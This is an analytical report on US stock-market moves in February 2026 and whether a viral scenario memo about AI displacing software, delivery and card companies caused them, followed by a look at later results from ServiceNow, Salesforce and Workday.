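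The S&P 500 closed at 6,908.86 on Thursday 26 February. It had closed at 6,909.51 on Friday 20 February, before the note, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/20/2026* (2026). The index had therefore fallen by 0.65 points, or less than 0.01%.

After Thursday's gain, the software ETF was about 2% above its level before the note. It was still down nearly 22% since the start of the year, while the S&P 500 was slightly up. Expedia, the travel-booking company, had fallen 7.4% on Monday, and Equifax, which sells credit data, had fallen 4.6%. Both had since risen above their prices of the previous Friday, Expedia by 7% and Equifax by 5%.

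### Block's job cuts and a bad inflation figure

On Thursday Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, said it would cut about 40% of its staff, or more than 4,000 people, leaving fewer than 6,000. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* that Dorsey, the company's co-founder and chief executive, gave AI as the reason. Dorsey told shareholders that "most companies are late" and that he expected the majority to make similar changes within a year. The cuts resembled the layoffs described in the Citrini note.

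Block's shares closed 16.8% higher on Friday. Yet Fortune (2026) notes that Dorsey also blamed the cuts partly on hiring too many people during the pandemic. It cites a January report by Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, which found that overhiring was also behind many layoffs that chief executives had blamed on AI. The announcement is therefore much better evidence of what investors will pay for than of how many jobs AI can do. The cuts were also small relative to the US labour market. In the week before the note, 212,000 people made new claims for unemployment benefit, less than half the weekly figure in Citrini's imagined recession.

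Other shares fell on Friday 27 February. Fifteen minutes after the market opened, the S&P 500 was down 0.9%, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) attributed to the cuts at Block, a second day of losses for Nvidia, and a poor inflation figure. The index recovered a little and closed down 0.4% at 6,878.88. The Dow lost 1.1% and the Nasdaq 0.9%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/27/2026* (2026).

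The inflation figure was for producer prices, the prices that businesses receive for what they sell. These rose 0.5% in January, and the core measure, which excludes the most volatile prices, rose 0.8%. Economists had expected 0.3% for both. Higher inflation makes the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, less likely to cut interest rates, and high rates are bad for share prices because investors then require a higher return.

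Bond yields give little support to *Weekly Wrap*'s claim that the report pushed back investors' expectations of a rate cut. The yield on two-year US government notes closely follows expectations for the Fed's rate, so it should have risen if investors expected rates to stay higher for longer. Instead it fell from 3.45% to 3.38%, and the ten-year yield ended at 3.96%, its lowest close of the year so far. Yields fall when investors buy government bonds, as they tend to do when they want safety or expect a weaker economy. Inflation may have hurt some shares on Friday, but something else must have worried bond investors more.

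Technology, down 2.2%, and financials, down 2.0%, were the only two of the S&P 500's eleven sectors to do badly that day. Nvidia fell a further 4.2% after it announced a $30 billion investment in OpenAI, taking its loss since Wednesday to more than 9%. The software ETF fell 1.3%. Among financial shares, Goldman Sachs fell by $68.78, or 7.4%, which lowered the Dow considerably. Apollo, one of the lenders in the Citrini note, fell 8.6% on the day that Market Financial Solutions, a British mortgage firm, collapsed.

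Airlines also fell, for reasons unrelated to AI. Oil rose 2.8% as talks between the United States and Iran went badly, and United Airlines lost 8.7%. Energy, healthcare, consumer staples and utilities all gained more than 1%.

### Three falling days?

Bacon writes in CNN's *The week when AI changed everything* that the stock market tumbled on three days because of investors' fears about AI. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq did fall on Monday, Thursday and Friday, but the Dow and the software ETF fell on only two days, and the ETF had one of its better days on Thursday. "Tumbled" is also a strong word for a loss of 0.5% or 0.4% in the S&P 500, which regularly moves that much in an uneventful week.

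More importantly, the three falls had different causes. On Monday investors sold shares in companies that AI might displace, and new tariffs hurt shares in general. Software shares had recovered most of Monday's loss before Nvidia's results came out. On Thursday investors sold Nvidia, which profits from AI, because they doubted that its customers could keep spending, and they bought software shares again. On Friday they sold because of both fears about AI, along with banking trouble, inflation and oil. Bacon does say that the week's fears about AI were both "bearish and bullish", but counting the three days together makes them look like one continuous retreat from the companies in the Citrini note.

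She also names Nvidia's "somewhat tepid outlook" as one of the causes. But the company had forecast sales about 8% above what analysts expected and 15% above those of the record quarter it had just finished. Investors reacted coolly, and Nvidia's shares had fallen $18.52 by Friday evening.

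## Did the note cause Monday's fall?

The Citrini note probably caused part of Monday's fall, and its effect is easiest to see in the shares of card companies. But investors had several other reasons to sell that day, and journalists disagreed about which mattered most. In *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral*, Westbrook (2026) wrote that the note had "unsettled global markets". Choe put tariffs first and didn't mention Citrini. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman said only that the note "may have played a role", because it is always hard to know why markets move on a particular day.

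Comparing the falls of different companies helps a little in separating the possible causes, because each piece of news threatened different companies. Most of the figures in the table come from Briefing.com's closing *Stock Market Update*. The airline figures are from Choe, the DoorDash figure is from Nazareth's *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles*, and the cybersecurity fund figure is from Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic continues to shake the market* (2026).

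| News | Companies it threatened | Falls on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl, a private lender, limits withdrawals (previous week) | Private-credit and private-equity firms | KKR 8.9%, Ares 7.0%, Blue Owl 3.4% |
| Anthropic previews Claude Code Security (20 Feb) | Cybersecurity firms | CrowdStrike 9.8%, cybersecurity ETF 4.65% |
| Trump raises his new tariff to 15% (21 Feb) | Companies that import what they sell | Williams-Sonoma 6.0%, lululemon 4.9%, Nike 3.6% |
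| Citrini note (22 Feb) | Software, delivery, card and private-credit companies | DoorDash more than 6.5%, American Express 7.2%, Capital One 8.8% |
| Anthropic's post on COBOL (23 Feb) | IBM and IT consultants | IBM 13.1% |
| Nassim Taleb's warning (23 Feb) | Software companies | Software ETF 4.7% |
| Snowstorm in the US Northeast | Airlines | United 5.2%, American 4.9%, Delta 3.7% |

### The tariffs

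On Friday 20 February the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump could not use emergency powers to tax imports, which ended his "reciprocal" tariffs. The ruling left some other tariffs in force (E*TRADE, 2026). Trump announced a new 10% tariff on imports under a 1974 trade law the same day, and raised it to 15% on Saturday. It could last 150 days, or longer if Congress agreed. On Monday morning, after news that the European Union was pausing approval of its trade deal with the United States, he threatened more tariffs on countries that tried to reopen such deals.

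A tariff raises costs for companies that make goods abroad and sell them in America, and the retailers and clothing brands in the table fell as expected. It doesn't directly threaten Datadog, which sells software to other companies, or American Express. Zacks' *Stock Market News for Feb 24, 2026* (2026) reports that 13 of the 30 companies in the Dow and five of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose on Monday. That makes it less likely that tariffs hurt all shares by making investors gloomier about the economy.

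It is also unclear how much the tariff news mattered. The 15% rate replaced tariffs that companies had already been paying, and Nazareth quotes Angelo Kourkafas of the investment firm Edward Jones as expecting little effect on economic activity. Hong Kong's main share index rose 2.5% on Monday and South Korea's rose 0.6%, although a higher American tariff would hurt Asian exporters. Those markets were also reacting to Friday's ruling for the first time, so their gains suggest only that investors there thought the ruling and the new tariff together were no worse than the old tariffs.

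Interest rates are a less likely cause. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said on Monday that a rate cut in March was a "coin flip". He had wanted a cut in January, so investors could have taken this as bad news for shares. If they had, government bond yields should have risen, but the ten-year yield fell from 4.08% to 4.03%.

### COBOL and the timing of IBM's fall

Anthropic's blog post *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) is about replacing programs written in COBOL, which Anthropic estimates handle 95% of cash-machine transactions in the United States. Most of the programmers who wrote them have retired, and later programmers changed the code for decades without updating the documentation. Finding out what the old programs do therefore costs more than writing new ones, so owners have kept them.

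Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is supposed to reduce that cost. It reads all of a company's code, works out which parts depend on each other, and documents what each part does. Engineers choose which part to replace first. Claude translates it into a modern language such as Java, and the engineers run both versions side by side to check that the results match. According to the post, this takes "quarters instead of years".

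Much COBOL runs on IBM's mainframes, the large computers used by banks and governments, and IBM sells consulting to the same customers. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) linked IBM's fall to the post. A senior IBM executive replied the same day in *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026), arguing that translating code and modernising the whole system it runs on are very different jobs. IBM had been saying for years that AI would make it easier to move away from COBOL, according to Itdaily's *Anthropic*. The post therefore gave investors little new information about the technology, but it was a reminder that a competitor was selling it.

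IBM's fall has a clear explanation, but it came too late to explain the fall in the rest of the market. The next table shows Monday's trading as reported in Briefing.com's updates, in New York time.

| Time | S&P 500 | Software ETF | American Express | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | −0.6% | | | |
| 11:35 | −0.9% | −4.6% | | |
| 12:05 | −1.0% | | −8.2% | |
| 13:10 | −1.0% | −5.0% | −7.6% | |
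| 13:30 | −0.8% | | −7.5% | Smaller than 4.4% |
| 14:30 | −1.1% | | | −9.9% |
| Close | −1.0% | −4.7% | −7.2% | −13.1% |

The 13:30 figure for IBM is inferred. *Stock Market Update* listed American Express, Salesforce and JPMorgan as the Dow's three biggest losers at that time. JPMorgan was third, down 4.36%, so IBM, which is also in the Dow, must have lost less. An hour later, *Stock Market Update* reported that IBM was down 9.9% and gave the COBOL post as the reason.

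*Stock Market Update* shows that the S&P 500 had lost 71.55 points by 12:05 and that the software ETF had taken nearly all of its loss by 11:35. The S&P 500 finished the day down 71.76 points. The COBOL post has a date but no time, so some investors may have read it in the morning. But it would be odd for them to sell Datadog and American Express first and wait until the afternoon to sell IBM.

### Taleb, cybersecurity and other news about single companies

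Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare and extreme events, spoke at an investment event in Miami on Monday. Finance News Network's *Taleb Warns of AI-Driven Market Fragility* reports that he told investors to expect more volatility and probably some bankruptcies among software companies. He also thought investors were too confident that today's leading AI companies would stay ahead. Bloomingbit's *"Black Swan" author Taleb* reports that Universa Investments, a fund known for protecting clients against market crashes, hosted the event and employs Taleb as an adviser.

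Taleb's warning should have hurt software companies and AI leaders. Software did fall, but Vlastelica and Ford place the warning after both the note and the COBOL post. If his remarks reached traders at about the time IBM was falling, software shares had already fallen most of the way. The warning was also a general opinion that many investors had heard before. It may have discouraged people from buying on Monday afternoon, but there is little reason to think it did more.

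Cybersecurity is harder to judge. Choe connects CrowdStrike's 9.8% fall with Claude Code Security, the tool Anthropic had announced on Friday. But investors had several hours to react that day, and had already sold CrowdStrike heavily. On Monday the cybersecurity ETF fell 4.65%, almost exactly as much as the general software ETF. Cybersecurity companies as a group therefore had no extra fall to explain, though CrowdStrike did.

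Other companies had news of their own. The investment bank Jefferies lowered its rating on Workday on Monday morning, citing departures of executives as well as AI, and Workday was down 8.5% by 14:30. Citigroup cut its target price for Expedia from $281 to $225. Expedia also fits the scenario in the Citrini note, in which AI shopping agents take business from travel sites. MGM Resorts, which runs casinos, lost 6.9%, though neither tariffs nor AI coding tools would do it much harm. Briefing.com's 13:10 *Stock Market Update* mentions that casino and travel shares had gained the week before, so some investors may have been taking profits.

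### Did the companies in the note do worse?

The fall in card companies' shares is the best evidence that the note caused Monday's fall. At 12:05, American Express was down 8.2%, Mastercard 3.7% and Visa 2.9%. *Stock Market Update* attributed the falls to concern that AI could replace many white-collar workers, whose spending on travel, entertainment and luxuries had been raising card companies' profits. It described American Express as most at risk because the company depends on well-paid professionals. Citrini makes the same argument, and American Express is also the card company hit hardest in its memo. No other item in Monday's news explains why investors would sell card companies in particular.

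Wells Fargo also told its clients on Monday that it disagreed with negative reports about AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is Wells Fargo Saying There’s A ‘Unique Opportunity’* (2026). Those reports raised the risks of mass unemployment and of stablecoins, which the Citrini note combines. Wells Fargo kept American Express as its top pick, with a target price of $425, about a third above Monday's close. Clients were probably asking about the argument, since the bank's analysts answered it that day.

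The evidence that the note caused the fall is slightly weaker for DoorDash. Its shares were down 7.4% at 10:05, little more than half an hour after trading opened. A quick fall makes sense if investors had read the note on Sunday, because it describes DoorDash losing its business. But *Stock Market Update* said at the time that DoorDash was giving back some of the gains that had followed its latest results. The two explanations could both be true, since investors worried by the note may have sold to take their profits from those gains.

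For private lenders, appearing in the note made no obvious difference. The Financial Times had reported the week before that Blue Owl was restricting withdrawals, and shares in similar firms were already falling. At 11:35 on Monday, Apollo was down 5.8%. Ares, a close competitor that isn't among the companies harmed in the note's scenario, was down 6.7%. In software too, the companies that fell most weren't in the note. C.H. Robinson, the freight broker that had lost 15% on 12 February, lost another 6.8%.

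Comparisons like these can overstate or understate the note's effect. Citrini picked companies that looked vulnerable to AI, and many investors had already noticed the same weaknesses. Such companies would probably have done badly on any day when people worried about AI, so comparing them with the whole market exaggerates the note's effect. But an investor who found the note convincing had good reason to sell Ares as well as Apollo, so comparing those two hides part of the effect.

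On 12 February, ten days before the note appeared, technology was the S&P 500's worst sector, falling 2.7%, according to that day's *Stock Market Update*. On 23 February, technology fell only 1.1%, and financial companies fell the most, by 3.3%. In the Citrini note, the damage also moves from software to card companies and lenders. Investors had worried about software for months, but selling on this scale in card companies was new.

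### Why shares opened flat

The first hour of trading on Monday is hard to explain if weekend news caused the fall. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), written for the broker Interactive Brokers just before 1 p.m. that day, reports that share futures (contracts that let people bet on an index while the stock market is shut) fell overnight and wiped out Friday's gains. They then recovered somewhat, and the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and even rose briefly. By then the 15% tariff had been public for two days and the note for 19 hours.

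Many investors had not read the note by Monday morning, so it could have moved prices gradually as people heard about it, instead of all at the open. Sosnick, who writes about markets for a living, had never heard of Citrini before that day and still hadn't been able to read the note by early afternoon. He was relying on news articles, which gave the note as the cause of the fall. Some investors learned of the note from reports that it was moving prices, and any who sold for that reason were reacting to other investors more than to Citrini's argument.

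FXStreet's *The Citrini report* says that traders were blaming the selling on the note by mid-afternoon in London (morning in New York), before the fall had ended. But it argues that the real cause was investors' crowded bet on AI. When so many people have bought shares for the same reason, any plausible story against it can persuade some of them to take their profits.

This argument would better explain a fall in chipmakers than in software shares. Chipmakers were the most crowded bet on AI, yet they held up fairly well on Monday. Software shares were already out of favour, and many investors were betting against them. The weaker claim, that nervous investors needed little persuading, is much easier to accept. Sosnick mentions that the market had also reacted to another recent essay, which compared the arrival of AI with the start of the Covid pandemic.

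Michael O'Rourke of the trading firm JonesTrading was struck that "a literal work of fiction" could do what actual bad news had not. Financial Times writers mocked the idea by checking how share prices moved when famous dystopian novels and films came out, as Slashdot's *Which Piece of Speculative Fiction Had the Greatest Single-Day Stock Market Impact?* reports. Monday's fall left the S&P 500 near the middle of its range for the previous twelve weeks, about 6,720 to 7,002.

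### Measuring the effect with an event study

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share with an event study. They work out how the share would normally have moved that day, given what happened to similar shares, and subtract this from what it actually did. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on the day, and M is the return on a benchmark, such as an index. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the benchmark, and α is the share's average return on days when the benchmark doesn't move. Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period. Suppose α is zero, β is 0.8 and the benchmark falls 5%. The share should then fall 4%, so if it falls 10%, its abnormal return is −6%. Adding the abnormal returns for several days gives the total effect over that period, provided nothing else affected the share.

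Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, used this method to study how announcements about AI agents affected companies that depend on old computer systems. The study covers 31 companies in three groups:

- eight sellers of IT services and systems, including IBM, Accenture, Cognizant and Oracle
- sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that may still run old systems, including JPMorgan, American Express and Capital One
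- seven large software and cloud companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, whose average return is the benchmark

Gong expected news about COBOL to hurt the IT sellers most, because they earn money from maintaining and replacing old systems. Banks might even gain, since replacing their systems would cost less.

The study uses Tuesday 24 February as its main date and gives no separate result for Monday. But it reports abnormal returns for Monday to Wednesday and for Tuesday to Wednesday, so subtracting the second from the first gives Monday's abnormal return.

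| Group | Mon–Wed | Tue–Wed | Monday, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT sellers | −6.39% | −0.92% | −5.5% |
| Financial companies | −2.61% | +0.26% | −2.9% |

Nearly all of the unusual fall in IT sellers' shares happened on Monday, before the date the study focuses on. Financial companies had a slightly positive abnormal return afterwards.

IBM pulls down the first group's average, since it is one of only eight companies, but it doesn't explain the whole result. Even if all of IBM's 13.1% loss counted as abnormal, the other seven would still have had an average abnormal return of about −4.4%. Those seven include consultants who modernise old software, so the COBOL post may be responsible. But they also include Accenture and Cognizant, which compete with the Indian IT companies that lose their contracts in the Citrini note. Either the post or the note could have made investors sell them.

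The fall in financial shares is evidence against COBOL as the main cause. Cheaper modernisation should save banks money, yet banks and insurers fell by more than their usual relation to software shares would predict. American Express and Capital One can account for at most 1.0 of the 2.9 percentage points, so the fall was widespread. The note could explain this, because it describes a scenario in which unemployed professionals spend less and then struggle with their mortgages. Tariffs and Blue Owl's troubles may also have contributed.

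Gong also tested whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance. After adjusting for how often companies mentioned old systems in their official filings, and for whether they were financial companies, IT sellers did 2.6 percentage points worse over the three days. The t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty, was −1.95, just short of the conventional threshold of slightly beyond 2 in either direction. Companies whose filings mentioned COBOL, mainframes and similar terms more often did not reliably fall further (t-statistic −0.95). This is another reason to doubt that the COBOL post did much damage beyond IBM, though a test of 31 companies is weak.

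The benchmark is a bigger problem for judging the note's effect. The study uses the seven software companies as its benchmark, so their average abnormal return is zero by definition and the fall in software is left out. The study measures only how much worse IBM or JPMorgan did than software companies that were also falling. One of the seven is ServiceNow, which loses customers and cuts staff in the memo. Trading in the seven companies also rose about as much as trading in the IT sellers, so investors were reacting to something about them too. A broad index that excluded technology would have been a better benchmark for this purpose.

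Another weakness is that Gong calculated α and β from roughly September to late January, which leaves out the heaviest selling of software shares. The usual relation between a bank's shares and software shares may have changed by late February. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) show in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* that event studies give misleading answers when their model of normal returns is wrong, as it almost always is. The error is especially large in volatile periods and when the timing of the event depends on what the market is doing. Both conditions apply here. Van Geelen wrote the note because software and financial shares had been falling, so some of the note's apparent effect may be the same fall continuing.

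Gong chose the dates to fit Anthropic's announcements and calls the results exploratory. The study wasn't designed to separate the effect of the COBOL post from that of the note, published less than a day earlier, and it can't do so. Research on other AI news has similar limits. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares market reactions across different kinds of company when Chinese developers released new models. It finds that a company's place in the industry mattered more than its nationality, but presents this as an interpretation because of limitations in the periods it measured.

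A more convincing study of 23 February would use minute-by-minute prices to check whether American Express and DoorDash fell as the note spread, and whether IBM fell within minutes of the first reports about COBOL. Briefing.com's updates are a crude version of this because there are long gaps between them, but they separate IBM's fall from the morning's selling better than Gong's daily figures can.

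### How much of the fall to put down to the note

By a rough calculation, financial and software companies together account for 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points of the S&P 500's 1.0% fall. Financial companies make up about an eighth of the index by value, so their 3.3% loss took about 0.4 points off it. Software made up 8.4% of the index in early February. Its fall took off another 0.3 points if software companies lost 3.2% on average, as Microsoft did, or 0.4 points if they lost 4.7%, as the ETF did.

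The note can't explain all of this. Investors had sold software just as heavily earlier in the month without it, and they had separate reasons to worry about private lenders and cybersecurity. But the note probably caused some of the fall, because the drop in card companies has no good alternative explanation and the selling of financial companies closely matches the note's story. If the note caused between a third and two-thirds of the losses in the two groups, it caused roughly a quarter to a half of the fall in the S&P 500. That range is a judgement, and its lower half seems more likely because software companies that the note didn't mention fell so heavily.

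The note's effect varied greatly between companies. It probably caused most of the fall in American Express and Capital One, and a good part of DoorDash's. It may have caused a third of the fall in software, where it gave investors a new reason to keep selling, as they had since January. It can explain only a small part of IBM's fall, most of which came after 13:30, when the rest of the market had almost stopped falling.

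## Can AI agents take the business of software sellers, delivery apps and card networks?

AI agents had taken little visible business from the largest software companies by December 2026. ServiceNow, Salesforce, Workday and IBM all reported that autumn that they were selling more software than a year before. The weakest figures were for revenue that customers had promised for more than a year ahead, which was growing much more slowly than current sales at Salesforce and Workday. Agents have barely begun to threaten delivery apps and card companies, because agents that can shop reached large numbers of people only in the autumn of 2026. In the Citrini note, agents damage these businesses in 2027.

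If customers wrote their own programs, a software company would lose them. If they employed fewer people who need a user license, it would sign smaller contracts. If they switched to cheaper new rivals, it would charge lower prices.

### Customers who write their own programs

The Citrini note describes a $500,000-a-year software contract, which a customer might try to replace with its own program. In an example with invented costs, two developers using AI agents copy the core of the program in two months for $80,000, at $20,000 a month each. Somebody then has to fix faults, keep intruders out and change the program whenever a connected system changes. If that takes two engineers at $200,000 a year each, the customer saves only $100,000 a year, while the 30% discount in the note would save $150,000 with no work. If agents become good enough for one engineer to do the job, the saving rises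 to $300,000 a year and building is the better choice. The argument therefore depends more on upkeep than on how fast an agent can write the first version.

The research firm Bernstein made a similar point about cybersecurity, where it thought writing code was seldom the bottleneck. Along with its program, CrowdStrike gives each customer the benefit of what it learns from attacks on other customers, and people to call during an attack. A company that used a copy of the program instead would get neither the knowledge nor the support.

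Programs that hold a company's core records are especially hard to replace. Even a payroll system that is right 99% of the time would pay 100 people wrongly each month at a company with 10,000 employees. To replace its payroll system, the company must move years of records, reset who can see whose salary, reconnect the banks and tax authorities, and usually run both systems in parallel for a while. Strategists at the fund manager BlackRock argue in Fund Library's *AI acceleration triggers software disruption* (2026) that software companies can thrive on AI if they have their own data, strong customer relationships or products built into work that customers can't interrupt.

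Citrini anticipated this reply. In its memo, investors expect the harm to fall on smaller products such as Asana, which make up about a third of a typical company's software spending, and they expect the record-keeping systems to be safe. They turn out to be wrong when ServiceNow has a bad quarter, mainly because its customers have fewer employees. Customers' reluctance to replace ServiceNow is a good reason to doubt that they will switch, but it doesn't protect the company from losing sales when they employ fewer people.

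There is little sign that ServiceNow's customers are leaving. 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's October call with analysts, gives its renewal rate as 98%. A renewal rate can miss customers who stay but pay less, like the purchasing manager in the memo, but if many customers had won 30% discounts, sales growth should have dropped. ServiceNow's subscription revenue grew 20.5% in the third quarter of 2026 after adjusting for exchange rates, the same rate that ServiceNow (2025) reported a year earlier.

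Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, also told the analysts about a company event with more than 125 other chief executives. He said they had learned to fear failed AI projects, programs that don't work together, and "vibe slop", meaning poor software made by prompting an AI. His company sells the alternative, so the anecdote is much weaker evidence than the renewal rate.

### What happens when a client cuts 15% of its staff

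Suppose a client pays $100 a month for software for each of its 2,000 employees, or $2.4 million a year. It uses the software for 1.2 million tasks a year, such as approving expenses or resetting passwords, so the seller could earn the same amount by charging $2 a task. The client then cuts 15% of its staff.

| Pricing | What happens to the work | Yearly bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By seat | Doesn't matter | $2.04 million | −15% |
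| Half by seat, half by use | AI agents take over the tasks | $2.22 million | −7.5% |
| By use | AI agents take over the tasks | $2.40 million | None |
| By use | Agents take over and do 20% more tasks | $2.88 million | +20% |
| By use | 15% of tasks disappear with the staff | $2.04 million | −15% |
| By use | 20% more tasks, but rivals push the price down to $1.40 | $2.02 million | −16% |

Pricing by use therefore protects the seller only if the work continues and the price holds. Some of the work will stop, because people who have left don't need new passwords, for example. Pricing by use can also hurt profits even when revenue doesn't fall. An extra seat costs the seller very little, but an agent uses computing power for every task. If that computing power costs 50 cents a task, the 1.2 million tasks would cost the seller $600,000, a quarter of the original bill.

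The loss is also gradual, because business customers often sign contracts for several years and can't give up seats until they renew. If every client cut 15% of its staff at once and a third of the contracts came up for renewal each year, revenue would fall by 5% in the first year. If only one client in five had cut staff, it would fall by 1%, which price rises and new customers could easily offset. The loss also depends on which employees go, since a company that lays off warehouse staff still needs all its Salesforce seats. If it lays off half its sales team, it may give up half of them.

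ServiceNow is moving towards pricing by use. In October it described Flow, a new help desk for companies that don't want its full product. Flow charges customers only for what they use. McDermott said that customers' use of ServiceNow's AI agents in live operations had risen more than thirteenfold in a year, but he didn't give the starting figure. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was still defending seats in December and called them "durable", according to Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*.

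### New rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic are the rivals that investors fear most. In July, ServiceNow's shares fell 6.5% in a day after a report that OpenAI planned a product for large companies. However, ServiceNow's revenue was growing by more than 20% a year (Fortune, 2026). By October, ServiceNow had extended a partnership with OpenAI and announced a plugin for ChatGPT. Workday made a similar agreement with Anthropic that month.

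Salesforce announced its own plugin, ChatGPTforce, in December. A salesperson can use it to prepare for a client meeting or update sales records by talking to ChatGPT. It connects to Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, as well. Salesforce already had similar links to Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Desiree Motamedi, who runs Salesforce's product marketing, told reporters that the permissions and controls a company has set up in Salesforce carry over to the chatbot.

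This arrangement makes Salesforce harder to replace in one way, because the chatbot needs accurate records and rules about who may change them, and Salesforce holds both. But it also makes switching easier. A salesperson who only ever talks to ChatGPT no longer cares which company's database it uses, and having to learn a new program was one of the things that kept customers from leaving. The effect on prices would appear over several years, as contracts come up for renewal.

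Established software companies are also entering each other's markets. McDermott said that customers were replacing their older customer-management systems with ServiceNow's, which puts ServiceNow in competition with Salesforce's main business. Salesforce has been buying possible rivals. It paid $3.6 billion for Fin and has agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, both of which automate customer service, and about $5.6 billion for the marketing company Braze. The three deals total about $11.9 billion, slightly more than Salesforce's revenue for a quarter.

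A price war should reduce profit margins, but Salesforce's margin has risen. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives an operating margin of 22.8% of revenue for the quarter to October, up from 21.3% a year earlier. Cost cuts could be offsetting some pressure on prices, but a severe price war would probably still have lowered the margin.

### ServiceNow's real October and the invented one

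Citrini made an unusually specific prediction about ServiceNow by writing a headline for the company's third-quarter 2026 results. ServiceNow published those results on 28 October. The table's actual figures come from Phillips (2026), *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days*, and the explanation for the slowdown from Moadel (2026), *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*.

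| | Citrini's memo | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Growth in net new contract value falls from 23% to 14% | Growth in contracted revenue for the next 12 months is 20.5%; ServiceNow expects 18.5% next quarter |
| Reason | Clients lay off staff and cancel seats; rivals and in-house programs push prices down | According to ServiceNow, some renewals came early |
| Staff | 15% cut | Neither Phillips nor Moadel mentions a cut |
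| Shares | Down 18% | Down 26.9% in a day |

The memo was right that ServiceNow's shares would fall over slower growth in its contracts, but it understated the drop, which was the shares' worst day since the company went public in 2012. The memo was wrong, or at least early, about the business. Revenue rose 20.5% to $4.11 billion, slightly more than analysts had expected, and ServiceNow forecast that subscription revenue would grow by more than 21% in the following quarter.

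The two growth rates in the first row measure different things. One is growth in contracted revenue, which is everything customers have agreed to pay over the next year, and the other is growth in net new contract value, which is only what the company has added. If a company has $100 million of yearly contracts and adds $20 million this year, after adding $18 million last year, its contracts grow by 20% but its net new contract value grows by only 11%.

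The memo looks closer to reality when its figure is compared with the yearly increase in ServiceNow's contracted revenue for the next 12 months. That revenue rose by $2.30 billion in the year to September 2026, from $11.35 billion to $13.65 billion, after rising by about $1.97 billion the year before. The increase was therefore some 17% larger, not far above the memo's 14%. This is a crude substitute for net new contract value, and it includes contracts that came with companies ServiceNow bought. It also can't show whether growth slowed from 23%, the alarming part of the headline.

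Gina Mastantuono, ServiceNow's chief financial officer, gave two benign reasons for the weaker outlook. Some customers renewed in the third quarter instead of the fourth, which made the third quarter look better and the fourth look worse. ServiceNow also helps customers set up large AI projects and records this work as services, which takes about half a percentage point off the next quarter's subscription growth. Both reasons are plausible, but neither explains the whole year's slowdown. In January, ServiceNow had expected its contracted revenue to grow by almost 23%, according to Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026). A fall from there to 18.5% is a real but gentle slowdown.

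Moadel's report that ServiceNow's revenue forecast fell short of expectations is probably mistaken. Moadel writes that the company forecast about $4.25 billion for the next quarter, when analysts expected $4.36 billion, but Phillips gives the $4.25 billion as the forecast for subscriptions alone. ServiceNow earned another $118 million from services in the third quarter, and a similar amount would bring the total to about $4.37 billion.

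ServiceNow's AI products are growing fast from a small base. The company raised its end-of-December target for their yearly contract value from $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion, which is about 11% of the $15.8 billion it expects from subscriptions in 2026. Some of that $1.7 billion may replace money that customers would have spent on older ServiceNow products.

### Salesforce and Workday

On 25 February, Salesforce published its first results since the Citrini note. Quarterly revenue rose 12% to $11.2 billion, the company's fastest growth in two years, as Green reported in *Closing Bell*. Its full-year forecast was weaker. Agentforce, its product for building AI agents, was bringing in more than $800 million a year, or less than 2% of total revenue at that quarter's pace.

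On 2 December, Salesforce reported that revenue for the quarter to October had risen 13% to $11.63 billion, more than analysts had expected. But it forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter, and its shares fell more than 10% in late trading.

Much of that apparent slowdown comes from Salesforce's purchase of Informatica, a data-management company, in November 2025. Informatica contributed $470 million to the latest quarter and nothing to the same quarter of 2025. Without it, revenue would have been $11.16 billion, between 8% and 9% more than the $10.3 billion that Salesforce (2025) reported for the earlier quarter. The next quarter's growth will look lower partly because Salesforce already owned Informatica for most of the quarter used for comparison. Analysts knew this but had still hoped for about 1% more revenue than the midpoint of the company's forecast.

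Workday's slowdown is harder to explain this way, because its recent acquisitions were much smaller. Its subscription revenue grew 12.8% in the quarter to October, and it expects 10% growth in the next one (Riley, 2026, *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat*). In September Workday said it would cut about 2.5% of its staff, a sixth of the cut that Citrini imagined for ServiceNow. Most of the jobs to be cut were in product development.

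In one quarter, Workday's AI products brought in new contracts worth nearly $150 million a year, more than three times the figure for the same quarter of 2025. Workday's yearly subscription revenue has risen by roughly $290 million each quarter over the past year, so AI products may now account for about half of its growth. If so, its older products are growing slowly. But the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the $290 million is net of the business Workday has lost.

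Longer contracts are the best place to look for seat compression, because customers who expect to employ fewer people should hesitate to commit to seats years ahead. The companies publish their total contracted revenue and the part due within 12 months, and the difference is the part due later. The table uses the companies' figures as reported by 金融界, Riley and, for Salesforce, 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (2026).

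| Growth over a year | Revenue | Contracted, due within 12 months | Contracted, due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow (to September) | 20.5% | 20.5% | About 24% |
| Salesforce (to October) | 13% | 14% | About 5% |
| Workday (to October) | 11.2% | 12.3% | About 3% |

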